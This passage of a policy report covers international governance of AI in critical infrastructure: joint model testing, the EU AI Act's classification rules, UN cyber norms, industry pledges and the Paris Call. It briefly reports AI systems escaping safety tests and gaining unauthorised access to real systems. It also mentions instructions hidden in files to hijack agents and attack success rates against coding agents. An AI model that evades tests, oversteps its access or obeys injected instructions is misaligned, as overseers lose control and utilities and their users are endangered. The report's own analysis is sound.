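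Singapore, Canada and France have started to address some of the gaps, each writing about one open question. Canada's institute argued for publishing as much as possible while withholding details that would help an attacker, such as sensitive cyber test data. Future work is to focus particularly on AI agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

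### What a hacking score says about a water plant

A model that scores well on capture-the-flag puzzles can find and exploit flaws in a system prepared for the purpose, which would help an attacker in a utility's office network. The score doesn't show whether the model can get from the office network to the pumps, understand a programmable logic controller (PLC), or change a chlorine dose without an operator noticing. Britain's tests on a simulated industrial network come closer to measuring these skills, but they are a national project, not a joint exercise of the Network. A low score isn't very reassuring either, because getting into a controller that is open to the internet takes less skill than most of the Cybench puzzles.

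The strand on fraud and leaks may be more relevant to plants, even though it did not involve industry. If a utility used an agent to read suppliers' manuals and prepare maintenance orders, an attacker could hide an instruction in a manual, much as the testers hid instructions in files. The low pass rates support the Five Eyes agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

None of the three exercises tested whether a model gives an operator safe advice. The model's general score would not show this either, because the result also depends on the plant's sensors, the limits on the equipment and the person who approves the dose. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that people use AI through applications built on models, while most research has tested the models themselves.

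The institutes can't test every plant, but they could write shared tasks for operators to adapt. One task might test a dosing model on readings from a flooded river, and another might include a faulty sensor. Such tasks would be much safer to share among ten governments than a test of whether a model can take over a programmable logic controller (PLC).

### Who runs the tests, and when?

Singapore and Britain each led part of all three exercises and ran models in each one. According to Adan and colleagues, there is no record of Kenya or Canada running a model in any of them. In the third exercise, Kenya wrote ten new fraud tasks, some of which mentioned the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa, but Singapore ran those tasks and the scoring followed Singapore's methods.

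Adan and colleagues call this a "control gap" and argue that taking part in a test doesn't give an institute the power to run one. They want each member to have direct access to the models and to lead at least one part of an exercise. They also acknowledge that they can't tell from published records whether Kenya and Canada wanted a bigger role. Canada is rich, so a lack of money can't fully explain why both countries had smaller roles.

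Dividing the work this way saves effort because ten institutes don't have to run identical tests. But if a Kenyan power company wants to buy a new model next year, Kenya's institute will need to repeat the tests on it, and no public record shows that the institute has the computing power to do so or the right to reuse the tools.

Testing a model before release can lead the developer to fix or delay it, while later testing can only warn users. If the model is open-weight, the developer can't recall copies already downloaded. The pilot and the cybersecurity strand both used models that anyone could already download, so the Network's exercises are not evidence of access before release.

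Some members have had early access separately. In 2024, Britain and the United States jointly tested two models before their release, but the companies took part voluntarily. *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* (Hersey, 2024) reported that Britain seemed to be moving away from making such tests compulsory. The United States also relies on a voluntary scheme. The EU is in a stronger position because its AI Act lets the Commission demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it. It is unclear how much access the other institutes get before release, and a small country has little to offer a developer in exchange.

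### Does the Network need the power to require tests?

The Network can't make a company submit a model, publish a result or delay a release, so a developer with something to hide can decline to have its model tested. Its members also haven't agreed on a level of risk at which they would act, so each government would have to decide alone how to respond, even to an alarming result.

The case for keeping the Network purely technical is that governments that disagree about regulation can still agree on how to test models. If the Network could block American models, the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, would almost certainly leave. Regulators can also use good methods written by others. For example, the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible, and the Network's guide could help developers show that theirs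 are.

On balance, it seems right to keep the Network technical and leave compulsory testing to national or EU law. A vote among ten members on whether to release a model would be slow and would probably turn into an argument about trade. But the Network has to keep producing technical results. It published three exercises in its first nine months and apparently none in the next sixteen, while agents improved greatly. It could run a fourth without new powers, and industrial systems would be a good subject.

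## Which international rules on AI in infrastructure are binding?

As of December 2026, no international rule written specifically for AI in infrastructure has started to apply. The EU AI Act comes closest, but its infrastructure duties do not begin until December 2027. The Council of Europe's treaty on AI is not yet in force, and the UN norms against damaging other countries' infrastructure are voluntary. Older international law binds states, but they disagree about how it applies to cyberattacks.

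| Rule | Whom it binds | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, infrastructure duties | Suppliers and users of some safety systems in the EU | Law, but applies from 2 December 2027 |
| UN Charter and customary international law | All states | In force, with disputes about cyberattacks |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | Countries that ratify it | Not in force |
| UN norms on infrastructure | Nobody | Voluntary, endorsed by the General Assembly |
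| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | Nobody | Political statement by 21 countries and the European Commission |

### What the EU AI Act covers

Most duties in the AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. In infrastructure, these are AI safety components used in managing road traffic, critical digital services such as cloud computing, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) read "safety component" narrowly. The AI must directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure, for instance by detecting a dangerous condition or shutting down a machine. A system that only makes the service cheaper or more efficient does not qualify. Neither does one used solely for cybersecurity. These examples come from the draft, some of them by way of the law firm McCann FitzGerald's *Critical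 Infrastructure Spotlight*:

| Use of AI | High-risk? |
|---|---|
| Pressure sensor in a drinking-water network | Yes |
| Adjusting traffic lights to the traffic | Yes |
| Spotting anomalies in a power grid's critical functions | Yes |
| Forecasting electricity demand, with safety handled separately | No |
| Predicting gas pipeline maintenance, with independent safety systems | No |
| Watching a grid's computer networks for attacks | No |

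The gas pipeline is not classed as high-risk, largely because its other safety systems work without the AI. This gives operators a reason to keep an independent fallback, as CISA and its partners recommend. It is harder to see why a tool that translates between a traffic control centre and drivers is high-risk when a robot that patrols a heating plant to detect problems is not.

It is also unclear how to classify a chlorine-dosing model. The draft would probably exclude it if its purpose were to save chemicals. But in July 2026 the EU adopted a new definition of a safety component, which includes any component whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property", as a wrong dose could. The Commission wrote its draft before the new definition became law. No final version could be found by early December, although Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*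 said that one was due by the end of the year. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledge that only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation.

The draft also limits the duties to operators that a national government has formally identified as critical entities under a separate EU directive, which could exclude many small utilities. If a city's water company is identified and a nearby town's is not, the two could install the same model and only the city's would count as high-risk. The town's company would have less paperwork, even though a dosing error would be just as harmful to its residents.

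Operators do not have to tell suppliers whether they are on the list; they can require compliance in the contract instead. A supplier that cannot tell which customers are listed may find it easier to build every unit to the higher standard.

### What suppliers and operators will have to do

The supplier of a high-risk system must manage the system's risks throughout its life, train it on suitable data, and design it so that a person can oversee it. The supplier must also document the system, ensure it keeps logs, and meet standards of accuracy and security. For the dosing model, this should mean checking whether the training data included floods and telling the utility when not to trust the output. The supplier assesses its own compliance, because the act requires outside assessors for some biometric systems but not for infrastructure systems.

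The utility must follow the supplier's instructions, assign trained staff to oversee the system, and keep the logs for at least six months. If it has reason to think the system is dangerous, it must stop using it and inform the supplier and the regulator. Serious incidents must also be reported by set deadlines. Much of this resembles the voluntary principles of December 2025, but a company that breaks these rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

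National regulators will do most of the enforcement. But the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the act, puts the Commission's AI Office in charge of many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. The office can search the company's premises and impose daily penalties of up to 5% of the company's average daily income or turnover.

Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* explains that the EU AI Act applies to suppliers worldwide if they put AI on the EU market. The act also covers foreign systems whose output is used in the EU, so an American supplier can't avoid it by running a dosing model in Texas and sending the recommendations to Germany. A supplier from outside the EU must appoint a representative there whom regulators can pursue.

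A Kenyan utility that buys the same model gets no rights under the act. It may still benefit if the supplier sells one version everywhere, and other governments could copy the law. The London think tank Chatham House argues that this "Brussels effect" has not yet appeared in AI, because many countries that might have followed the EU have turned away from strict regulation or towards deals with the United States or China.

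### The 16-month deferral

The infrastructure duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026. In July, the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the technical standards were late and several countries had been slow to set up their regulators. The delay was reasonable, since suppliers would otherwise have had to show that they met the requirements before there were engineering standards for them.

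The exemption for older systems is more worrying. Systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt unless their design changes significantly, and the amending law makes clear that this covers new units of an existing model. A company that sells its first dosing system in November 2027 could sell identical ones in 2035 without meeting the high-risk requirements. Plants often keep equipment for decades, so some of those units might still be running in the 2050s. The exemption also gives suppliers a reason not to redesign an old model, even to make it safer.

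AI systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030, regardless of their age. Many European water utilities are publicly owned, so the deadline's effect on the water sector depends largely on how many of them count as public authorities.

Other EU rules cover risks that these duties leave out. Since August 2025, the AI Act has also required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which can include help with cyberattacks. From 11 December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of connected products to sell them with secure default settings. It will probably do more than the AI Act to address the exposed controllers that attackers exploited in 2026, even though it isn't a law about AI.

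### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024, is the first binding international treaty devoted to AI. The Council is a human rights organisation of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Countries outside Europe can also join the treaty, and Canada, Japan and the United States are among the signatories.

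Governments that ratify the convention must ensure that public bodies use AI consistently with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must also assess and manage the risks, provide remedies for people whose rights are violated through the use of AI, and consider whether to ban some uses. The convention sets no standard for how reliable a dosing model should be. Its duties would matter more if, for example, a public utility used AI to decide whose water to restrict in a drought, because residents would have a stronger claim to an explanation and a remedy.

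A government need not apply the convention to activities that protect its national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. The convention does not cover national defence. A government could therefore plausibly claim an exemption for AI that defends its power grid against foreign hackers.

Negotiators of the Council of Europe's AI convention could not agree to impose the same duties on private companies as on public bodies, even though private companies run much of the world's infrastructure. Each party must address the risks from private companies, but it may either apply the convention's main duties to them or take "other appropriate measures". Norway has chosen the first option and Ukraine the second, and the EU will use its AI Act, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

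In late October 2026 the database listed 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The convention needs five ratifications to take effect, including at least three from Council of Europe member states, and the EU is not a member state. Even if four more governments ratified in December, the convention would not take effect until April 2027. It would probably change little inside the EU, where the AI Act already covers similar issues in much more detail.

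### The UN norms and international law

In 2015 experts from 20 governments, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on 11 norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. The most relevant ask a state:

- not to carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that breaks international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public
- to protect its own critical infrastructure
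- to help when another state asks because its infrastructure is under attack, and to act on requests to stop attacks coming from its own territory

A UN working group's final report in July 2025 again described such norms as voluntary and non-binding, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations.

The word "intentionally" could cause more trouble as governments start to use AI agents. If a spy agency sends an AI agent to copy files from a power company and the agent crashes the controllers by mistake, the government could say it never intended any damage. Something similar happened without AI in 2017, when the NotPetya malware spread far beyond its targets in Ukraine and disrupted ports and factories around the world. The United States and Britain attributed the malware to the Russian military.

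The UN Charter's ban on the use of force is binding, as is the customary rule against coercing another state in its internal affairs. Several governments reaffirmed at the UN in 2026 that the Charter applies to cyberspace, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security advances work, shifts focus to implementation*.

States still have to decide what counts as a violation. Most legal experts would treat a cyberattack as a use of force if it killed as many people as a bombing. Cutting off a town's water for an afternoon is a much harder case. France considers that breaking into its systems can violate its sovereignty, while Britain doesn't accept sovereignty as a separate rule that a cyber operation can break. International law does not generally forbid spying, which often begins the same way as sabotage.

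These rules still apply when a state uses AI in an attack, because a state is responsible for what its officials do with their tools. For attacks by criminals, the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime requires its roughly 80 parties to outlaw breaking into computers by any method, but Russia and China have not joined it.

### Have states followed the norms?

The norm against damaging infrastructure has not prevented attacks. On 23 December 2015, the day the General Assembly endorsed the norms, hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine for several hours. The United States later charged six Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. In February 2022, just before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, an attack disabled modems on the Viasat satellite network, cutting the remote connection to about 5,800 wind turbines in Germany. The EU, Britain and the United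 States blamed Russia, which denies carrying out such attacks.

Intrusions that do no damage are harder to judge. Even if American agencies are right about Volt Typhoon's aims, it is unclear whether China broke the norm, because the group had not yet impaired any service. The United States faces similar suspicions. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that it had placed malicious code in Russia's power grid, but President Trump denied the report. If the norm forbids only damage and lets states prepare attacks, it gives utilities very little protection.

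The norms have been somewhat more useful for assigning blame, because governments that impose sanctions can cite a standard the accused state has accepted. The United States sanctioned six Iranian officials in February 2024 over the CyberAv3ngers attacks on water systems, but Iranian-affiliated hackers were attacking American controllers again by March 2026. The duty to help has a better record. Since 2023, a group of Western governments has coordinated civilian cyber aid to Ukraine through the Tallinn Mechanism, though they would probably have helped a partner at war without any norm.

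A treaty with the same wording as the voluntary norms might do little better. The UN Charter is binding, but that did not prevent the invasion of Ukraine, which the General Assembly condemned as a violation of the Charter. The norms mainly lack an agreed way to establish who carried out an attack and hold that state accountable. However, nobody can count the attacks that governments decided against because of the norms, so these cases probably make the norms look weaker than they are.

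### What the UN's cyber forum has done about AI

Meyer (2026) observes in *Global Cyber Security* that the UN has discussed state hacking for more than two decades, but that technology and great-power rivalry moved faster than its work on norms. In July 2025 governments agreed to replace a series of temporary groups with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism. It covers threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for countries with weaker defences.

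The group that preceded the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security had no mandate to address AI (EU Cyber Direct, *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security*), although its final report mentioned the need to secure AI systems and their training data. AI came up at the Global Mechanism's first full session, held in New York from 20 to 24 July 2026. The EU wanted practical work on protecting infrastructure and on what AI means for cybersecurity (EEAS, *EU promotes global cooperation on cybersecurity at first UN Global Mechanism session*, 2026). Thailand asked for training to cover AI and the security of operational technology (OT) (United Nations, transcript of the *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism*, 2026).

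No decision on AI is known to have followed. The forum's two specialist groups were due to hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December, according to UNODA, the UN's disarmament office.

The UN Global Mechanism takes all its decisions by consensus, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, so any binding rule would be hard to adopt. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements in July, according to NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by a Russian information security association. Russia's record in Ukraine weakens its case. Western governments have long resisted such agreements because they think existing law is enough and fear that a treaty would help governments control what people say online.

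### Proposals for an international AI body

The most ambitious recent proposal is the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models", which the Dutch government published on 22 September 2026. Leaders and ministers from 21 countries, including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia and Singapore, signed it with the European Commission (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). The signatories said that AI systems had recently escaped safety tests and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

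The signatories want mandatory testing before release, with outside experts given enough access to judge the risks. They also want governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents. They ask UN members to consider a new international body that would set standards, check compliance and bring governments together when AI reaches agreed levels of capability.

The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign. Britain was not necessarily opposed, since Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's G20 presidency.

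The UN Security Council met on 23 September, the day after the call appeared. It could impose binding duties on every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto a resolution, and at least four of them had not signed the call. No binding Council decision on AI is publicly known. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight. His term ends on 31 December 2026, so a successor will have to pursue the framework.

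In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish China's planned World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably be based in Shanghai (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). Chinese officials present it mainly as a way to cooperate on innovation, and so far it does not look like a body that would carry out inspections.

The case for an international body with real powers is that national rules apply only within a country's borders, but the same AI model can be used in many countries. If utilities in thirty countries depend on one model, a government that finds a dangerous fault can't compel a foreign developer to fix it or be sure that the other 29 governments know about it. Civil aviation is a partial precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets common standards and audits how well countries enforce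 them, but leaves enforcement to national regulators. A similar arrangement for AI would particularly help countries that buy advanced models and can't test them.

Opponents of binding rules have practical as well as political reasons. Chatham House argues that Washington has no incentive to constrain its companies through an international agreement when it can regulate them at home, and that China can't accept inspections that give outsiders access to confidential models. UN bodies lack enforcement powers and the speed to keep up with the technology, and seeking consensus tends to weaken whatever they agree on. Many developing countries also care more about access to AI than about restricting it. Tanner and colleagues report that in the consultations for the UN's new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, governments put building their own capacity first, while most other participants put safety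 first.

The UN's scientific panel on AI found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. This concentration supports both sides, because an inspectorate would have relatively few places to watch but would oversee at most about a tenth of that capacity if neither country took part.

Chatham House expects serious international governance to emerge only after a crisis, when doing nothing has become worse than acting. That may be right about an inspectorate, but the 21 signatories could make independent testing a condition of selling the strongest models in their own countries without waiting, much as the EU already sets conditions for selling in its market. A developer might withdraw its model rather than comply, and a small country acting alone would have little bargaining power. Germany, Canada and Australia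 would have more if they acted together.

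## What do forums with companies and civil society add?

Forums that include companies give governments information and promises they can't get from one another. AI developers have a fairly good record of keeping promises that had a deadline and were easy to check, but a much poorer record on other promises. The newest promises, in the Paris Call of November 2026, have no deadlines, and neither the United States nor China signed the call.

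### Why companies are at the table

Private companies own much of the infrastructure that governments want to protect. They supply England's water and most American households' electricity, and they run the big cloud services. A government that promises to keep these services running depends on the companies' engineers to do it.

AI developers also know things about their models that nobody else does. According to Tanner and colleagues, participants at a July 2026 meeting of officials and experts complained that outsiders see little of how the leading developers manage risk beyond what the companies publish. If a model behaves strangely during training, a government may learn of it only by asking the people who trained it.

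A few technology companies control most of the strongest models and the data and computing power behind them. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, conclude that these companies need to participate actively because voluntary disclosure alone is not enough. They also warn that small states may end up negotiating with firms whose technical advantages have given them political influence.

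A company can shape a rule in its favour without lying. If it holds the only test results, it chooses which ones to show. It can also send engineers to every drafting meeting, which a charity or a small country can't afford. *Time* magazine reported that in 2022 OpenAI argued to EU officials that its general-purpose models were not in themselves high-risk. The final AI Act did not put such models in the high-risk category by default. That may have been the right decision, since a model that drafts emails poses less risk than a system that controls chlorine dosing. Lobbying is hard to assess because a rule that suits a company may still be sensible.

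### How the forums differ

| Forum | Who attends | Who decides | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits since 2023 | Governments, AI companies, researchers, some civil society | Each participant chooses what to sign | Declarations and company promises |
| G7 Hiroshima process | G7 governments, the OECD, organisations that choose to report | G7 governments set the code; each organisation writes its own report | A code of conduct and published reports |
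| UN Global Dialogue | UN members, companies, civil society, scientists | Nobody, because it does not negotiate | A summary by the co-chairs |
| Technical standards bodies | Engineers, many of them from companies | Usually national standards bodies | Technical standards |
| ITU's AI for Good | UN agencies, governments, companies, researchers | The ITU and its partners set the programme | Workshops and a commission of leaders and executives |

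Britain held the first AI summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and Seoul, Paris and New Delhi followed. The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced the most specific company promises. Sixteen companies signed its Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and the number later rose to 20, including Zhipu AI of China. Each promised to assess its models for severe risks, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and not develop or deploy a model if the company couldn't keep the risk below those thresholds. Each also promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit in February 2025. The companies set their own thresholds, so two of them could keep the same promise while accepting very different risks.

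### The Hiroshima reports

The Hiroshima process began in 2023, when Japan chaired the G7 group of rich democracies. It produced a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. Since February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, has collected reports in which companies describe how they manage risks. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the first to pledge to submit one, according to Digital Policy Alert's *OECD launched framework to monitor application of the G7 Hiroshima AI Code*.

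On 28 May 2026 the OECD launched a second, simpler version that covers AI agents. It has separate questions for organisations that develop models, build applications or use AI in their work (OECD, 2026). The last group could include a utility with a dosing model. By the end of May, more than 50 organisations had pledged to report, including the Paris transport operator RATP, several telephone companies and a preparatory school. No water or electricity supplier is recognisable on the list, so the process provides little information yet about how plants use AI.

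The reports make companies easier to compare, but they are the companies' own accounts. Political support is uncertain. The G7's digital ministers welcomed the new version, according to Digital Watch's *G7 digital and technology ministers agree on priorities on AI*. In June, G7 leaders had a working lunch with technology executives at their summit in Évian, but their final texts did not mention the process, Tanner and colleagues note.

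### The UN Global Dialogue

The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. All 193 UN members could attend, and 163 countries sent delegations. Many of these countries have no place in the G7 or the network of AI safety institutes. More than 3,000 people took part, from governments and over 1,000 companies, charities and other organisations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*.

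The General Assembly designed the Dialogue for discussion and gave it no power to negotiate a treaty. Camelli and de Mooij point out that the Assembly also provided no new money from the UN's regular budget, so the organisers depend on voluntary contributions. A second session is due in New York in May 2027, and the Dialogue has no mandate to meet after that.

In the six months before Geneva, organisations and individuals sent the organisers more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (the skills, computing power and institutions a country needs to use and oversee AI) above safety, which most other groups ranked first. These rankings are a rough guide to what each group wants, because the people who write to a UN consultation are not a representative sample.

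Building a country's AI capacity and improving its safety conflict less than they appear to. A Kenyan engineer who learns to test a dosing model does both. But the two priorities compete for money. A government with one budget for AI may have to choose between a data centre and a team of testers, and the data centre is easier to show to voters.

### What the scientific panel found about security

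A panel of 40 scientists and other experts advises the Dialogue. The General Assembly approved the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). The panel's co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, published in July 2026, concluded that AI agents greatly expand the range of possible attacks on critical infrastructure and are themselves easy targets. In documented tests, attacks on widely used coding agents succeeded up to 84% of the time.

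Models have also become much better at finding and exploiting flaws. On a test in which an agent must reproduce known flaws in real software, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Firefox's developers fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025, then fixed 423 in April 2026 with the help of advanced models. These figures come from ordinary software rather than power stations or water plants, but utilities' offices run much the same software as other offices.

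The panel thinks poorer countries are more exposed because they depend on foreign software, are less able to recover, and appear less in the data that AI learns from. It also found no reliable way to keep control of highly autonomous systems. Its mandate excludes military AI, so it can advise on criminal attacks on a power grid but not on attacks planned by an army.

The panel called summits, standards bodies and similar forums "thematic, partial and ad hoc". It counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to company codes, and found little evidence that they work in practice.

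### Is the panel independent?

Governments argued about the independence of the UN's AI panel before it existed. Developing countries wanted governments to have some say in its administration and a larger role in choosing experts, while richer countries opposed giving governments any way to influence it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

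A week after the panel reported, five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden argued that it had not shown its independence from industry or governments (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026, *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*). The panel names its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private fund financed by technology wealth), but the researchers object that it does not disclose the amounts or conditions of the donations, or publish declarations of its members' interests. They also point out that the panel warns against relying on developers' own safety tests but uses developers' figures for its claims about what AI can do.

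The critics say that none of this is evidence of capture, but the missing declarations still matter. The members include Silvio Savarese, who has led AI research at Salesforce, and Jian Wang, who founded Alibaba's cloud business. People like them know the technology first-hand, but readers should be able to see what they own and who pays them. The World Health Organization and the UN's climate panel both require their experts to disclose such interests.

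There is less reason to worry about government influence. The AI panel states that it had full discretion over its report, and each member has promised not to take instructions from any government. Tucker and colleagues think it unclear, however, whether the panel faces anything like the line-by-line approval that governments give the climate panel's main summary. The reliance on developers' figures will be the hardest problem to fix, because there is often no other source for the newest models. Independent tests by AI safety institutes would help if the institutes publish the results.

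### Standards bodies and AI for Good

Technical standards get less attention than summits but may affect plants more. ISO and the IEC jointly run the main international committee on AI standards. A European committee, JTC 21, is writing the standards for the EU AI Act and had approved its first by July 2026. Once the European Commission formally accepts such a standard, regulators presume that a supplier who follows it meets the matching legal duty. A standard could therefore determine whether a dosing model's training data must include data from floods.

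This gives the people who draft standards a great deal of influence. In 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found that more than half of the JTC 21 members it could identify came from companies or consultancies. National standards bodies hold the votes, but they vote on text that these experts have written. But suppliers' engineers also helped write IEC 62443, the main series of security standards for industrial control systems, which has made plants safer. A committee without industry would write standards that nobody could implement, so it would be better to pay for independent engineers and people from small utilities to attend than to exclude companies.

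The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a UN agency, also works on standards, including ways to benchmark AI. Its annual AI for Good summit, which ran from 7 to 10 July in Geneva, included sessions on testing and the security of AI agents.

That month the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission with President Paul Kagame of Rwanda and Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state or government from Nigeria, Singapore and Estonia and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic. Its first priority is connecting the 2.2 billion people who are still offline. The executives could do a lot to help, but some of their companies also sell the chips and cloud services that such a plan would probably require.

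### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) contains the signatories' main promises.

| Subject | Promise | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | All will set up a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks | Builds on existing frameworks; no risk limits |
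| Results | All will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a public repository | No agreed definition of "non-sensitive" |
| Safety standards | All will comply strictly with standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent evaluation | Adds little where a country has no such standards |
| Liability | Governments recognise that laws should make clear who is responsible for large-scale damage, including across borders | No promise to pass a law |
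| Disclosure | Developers will disclose models' capabilities, limitations and known risks | No required level of detail |
| Outside testers | Developers will support independent evaluation | Only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Shutdown | Developers will build ways to stop a model, including during training and internal use | Covers only operations within their control |
| Open-weight models | Developers acknowledge the danger of people removing safeguards | No promised action |
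| Company governance | Developers will work on clear responsibilities and independent oversight | No standard to meet |
| Warnings | All will share information on serious incidents and support early warning | Will only explore whether a new mechanism would help |
| Whistleblowers | Governments will offer secure, confidential channels | No minimum legal protection |

None of these promises has a deadline. The French group CeSIA, which works on AI safety, said the declaration lacked teeth.

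The shutdown promise is the most definite, since a developer either has a working switch or doesn't. The switch can't turn off copies of a model that people have already downloaded. A shutdown could also cause trouble for a utility that depends on the model, because the developers did not promise to warn customers first.

The promise on outside testing is much weaker. Developers will support it "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", so a company that already decides for itself who tests its models could keep doing so.

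The Dutch government lists nine governments: Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The nine companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Early reports counted six governments and ten companies. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives that earlier list, which includes Sakana AI, a Japanese company that is not on the Dutch list. It also names four civil society and research groups, including Bengio's organisation LawZero, and says others may still sign.

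The United States, China, Google and Meta did not join the Paris Call, although US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Google and Meta had already signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September with Anthropic, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. It commits each company to internal controls, an independent external auditor and a board committee to review the auditor's findings (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). President Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its promise of an outside auditor is firmer than anything on outside testing in the Paris Call, but the accord gives other governments no part in the process.

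Britain, France and Japan signed the Paris Call after not joining September's Call for Control, which asked for mandatory testing. The Paris Call's softer wording probably made it easier for them, and for the companies, to sign. Whether their support justifies the softer wording depends on what the signatories do next.

### Do companies keep such promises?

The Seoul commitments are the best test so far because they had a deadline. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, counted 12 of the 20 signatories with published safety frameworks by March 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI had written theirs before Seoul, so those two aren't evidence that the commitments worked. But Amazon, Meta and Microsoft published theirs in early February 2025, just as the deadline arrived, so it seems to have made a difference. The other eight signatories missed the deadline and faced no penalty.

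Companies can publish a framework without following it. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without promptly publishing detailed safety information. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments, and the Seoul text did not name anyone to settle the dispute.

In 2025, Jennifer Wang and colleagues examined a different set of promises, which 16 companies had made to the White House from 2023 onwards. They scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed. The average was a little over half of the available points, and OpenAI scored highest, with 83%. On protecting a model's parameters from theft, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. Some of those companies may have had good security without disclosing it, but outsiders can't distinguish them from companies that broke their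 promise.

There is some evidence that companies have held back products. The United Nations panel found that leading developers had begun to restrict models that exceeded their own risk thresholds, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos. The Seoul signatories promised this kind of restraint. But the developer still sets the threshold and decides when a model has crossed it, and a company under more commercial pressure might decide differently.

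Researchers and campaigners outside the companies did most of this checking, which may be civil society's most useful contribution to these forums. They can only check information they have access to, so the Paris Call's promise to publish test results matters more than its modest wording suggests. The declaration was less than four weeks old in early December, too new to judge. The promise of a public repository will be the easiest to check, because anyone can see whether it exists and whose results are missing.

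## How would countries warn each other of a serious AI incident?

Countries would mostly rely on the channels they built for cyberattacks. No international warning system for AI incidents appears to be running yet, though the Paris declaration of November 2026 promises rapid alerts about AI, and the United States and China have agreed to set up a channel. The cyberattack channels can spread news of a software flaw across Europe in hours, as they did in October 2026. They are much less likely to carry news of an AI system that has gone wrong by itself, because many reporting rules cover only attacks or very serious harm.

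### From the plant to the model developer

Suppose a water plant's dosing model begins to recommend too much chlorine. The staff have to notice the error and then suspect the model rather than the sensor. The plant tells its national incident response team, often called a CERT or CSIRT, which takes reports of cyberattacks and coordinates the response. That team can alert its counterparts abroad and contact the equipment maker, which knows who else bought the product. If the maker built the product on another company's AI model, it will have to ask that company whether a recent change caused the fault.

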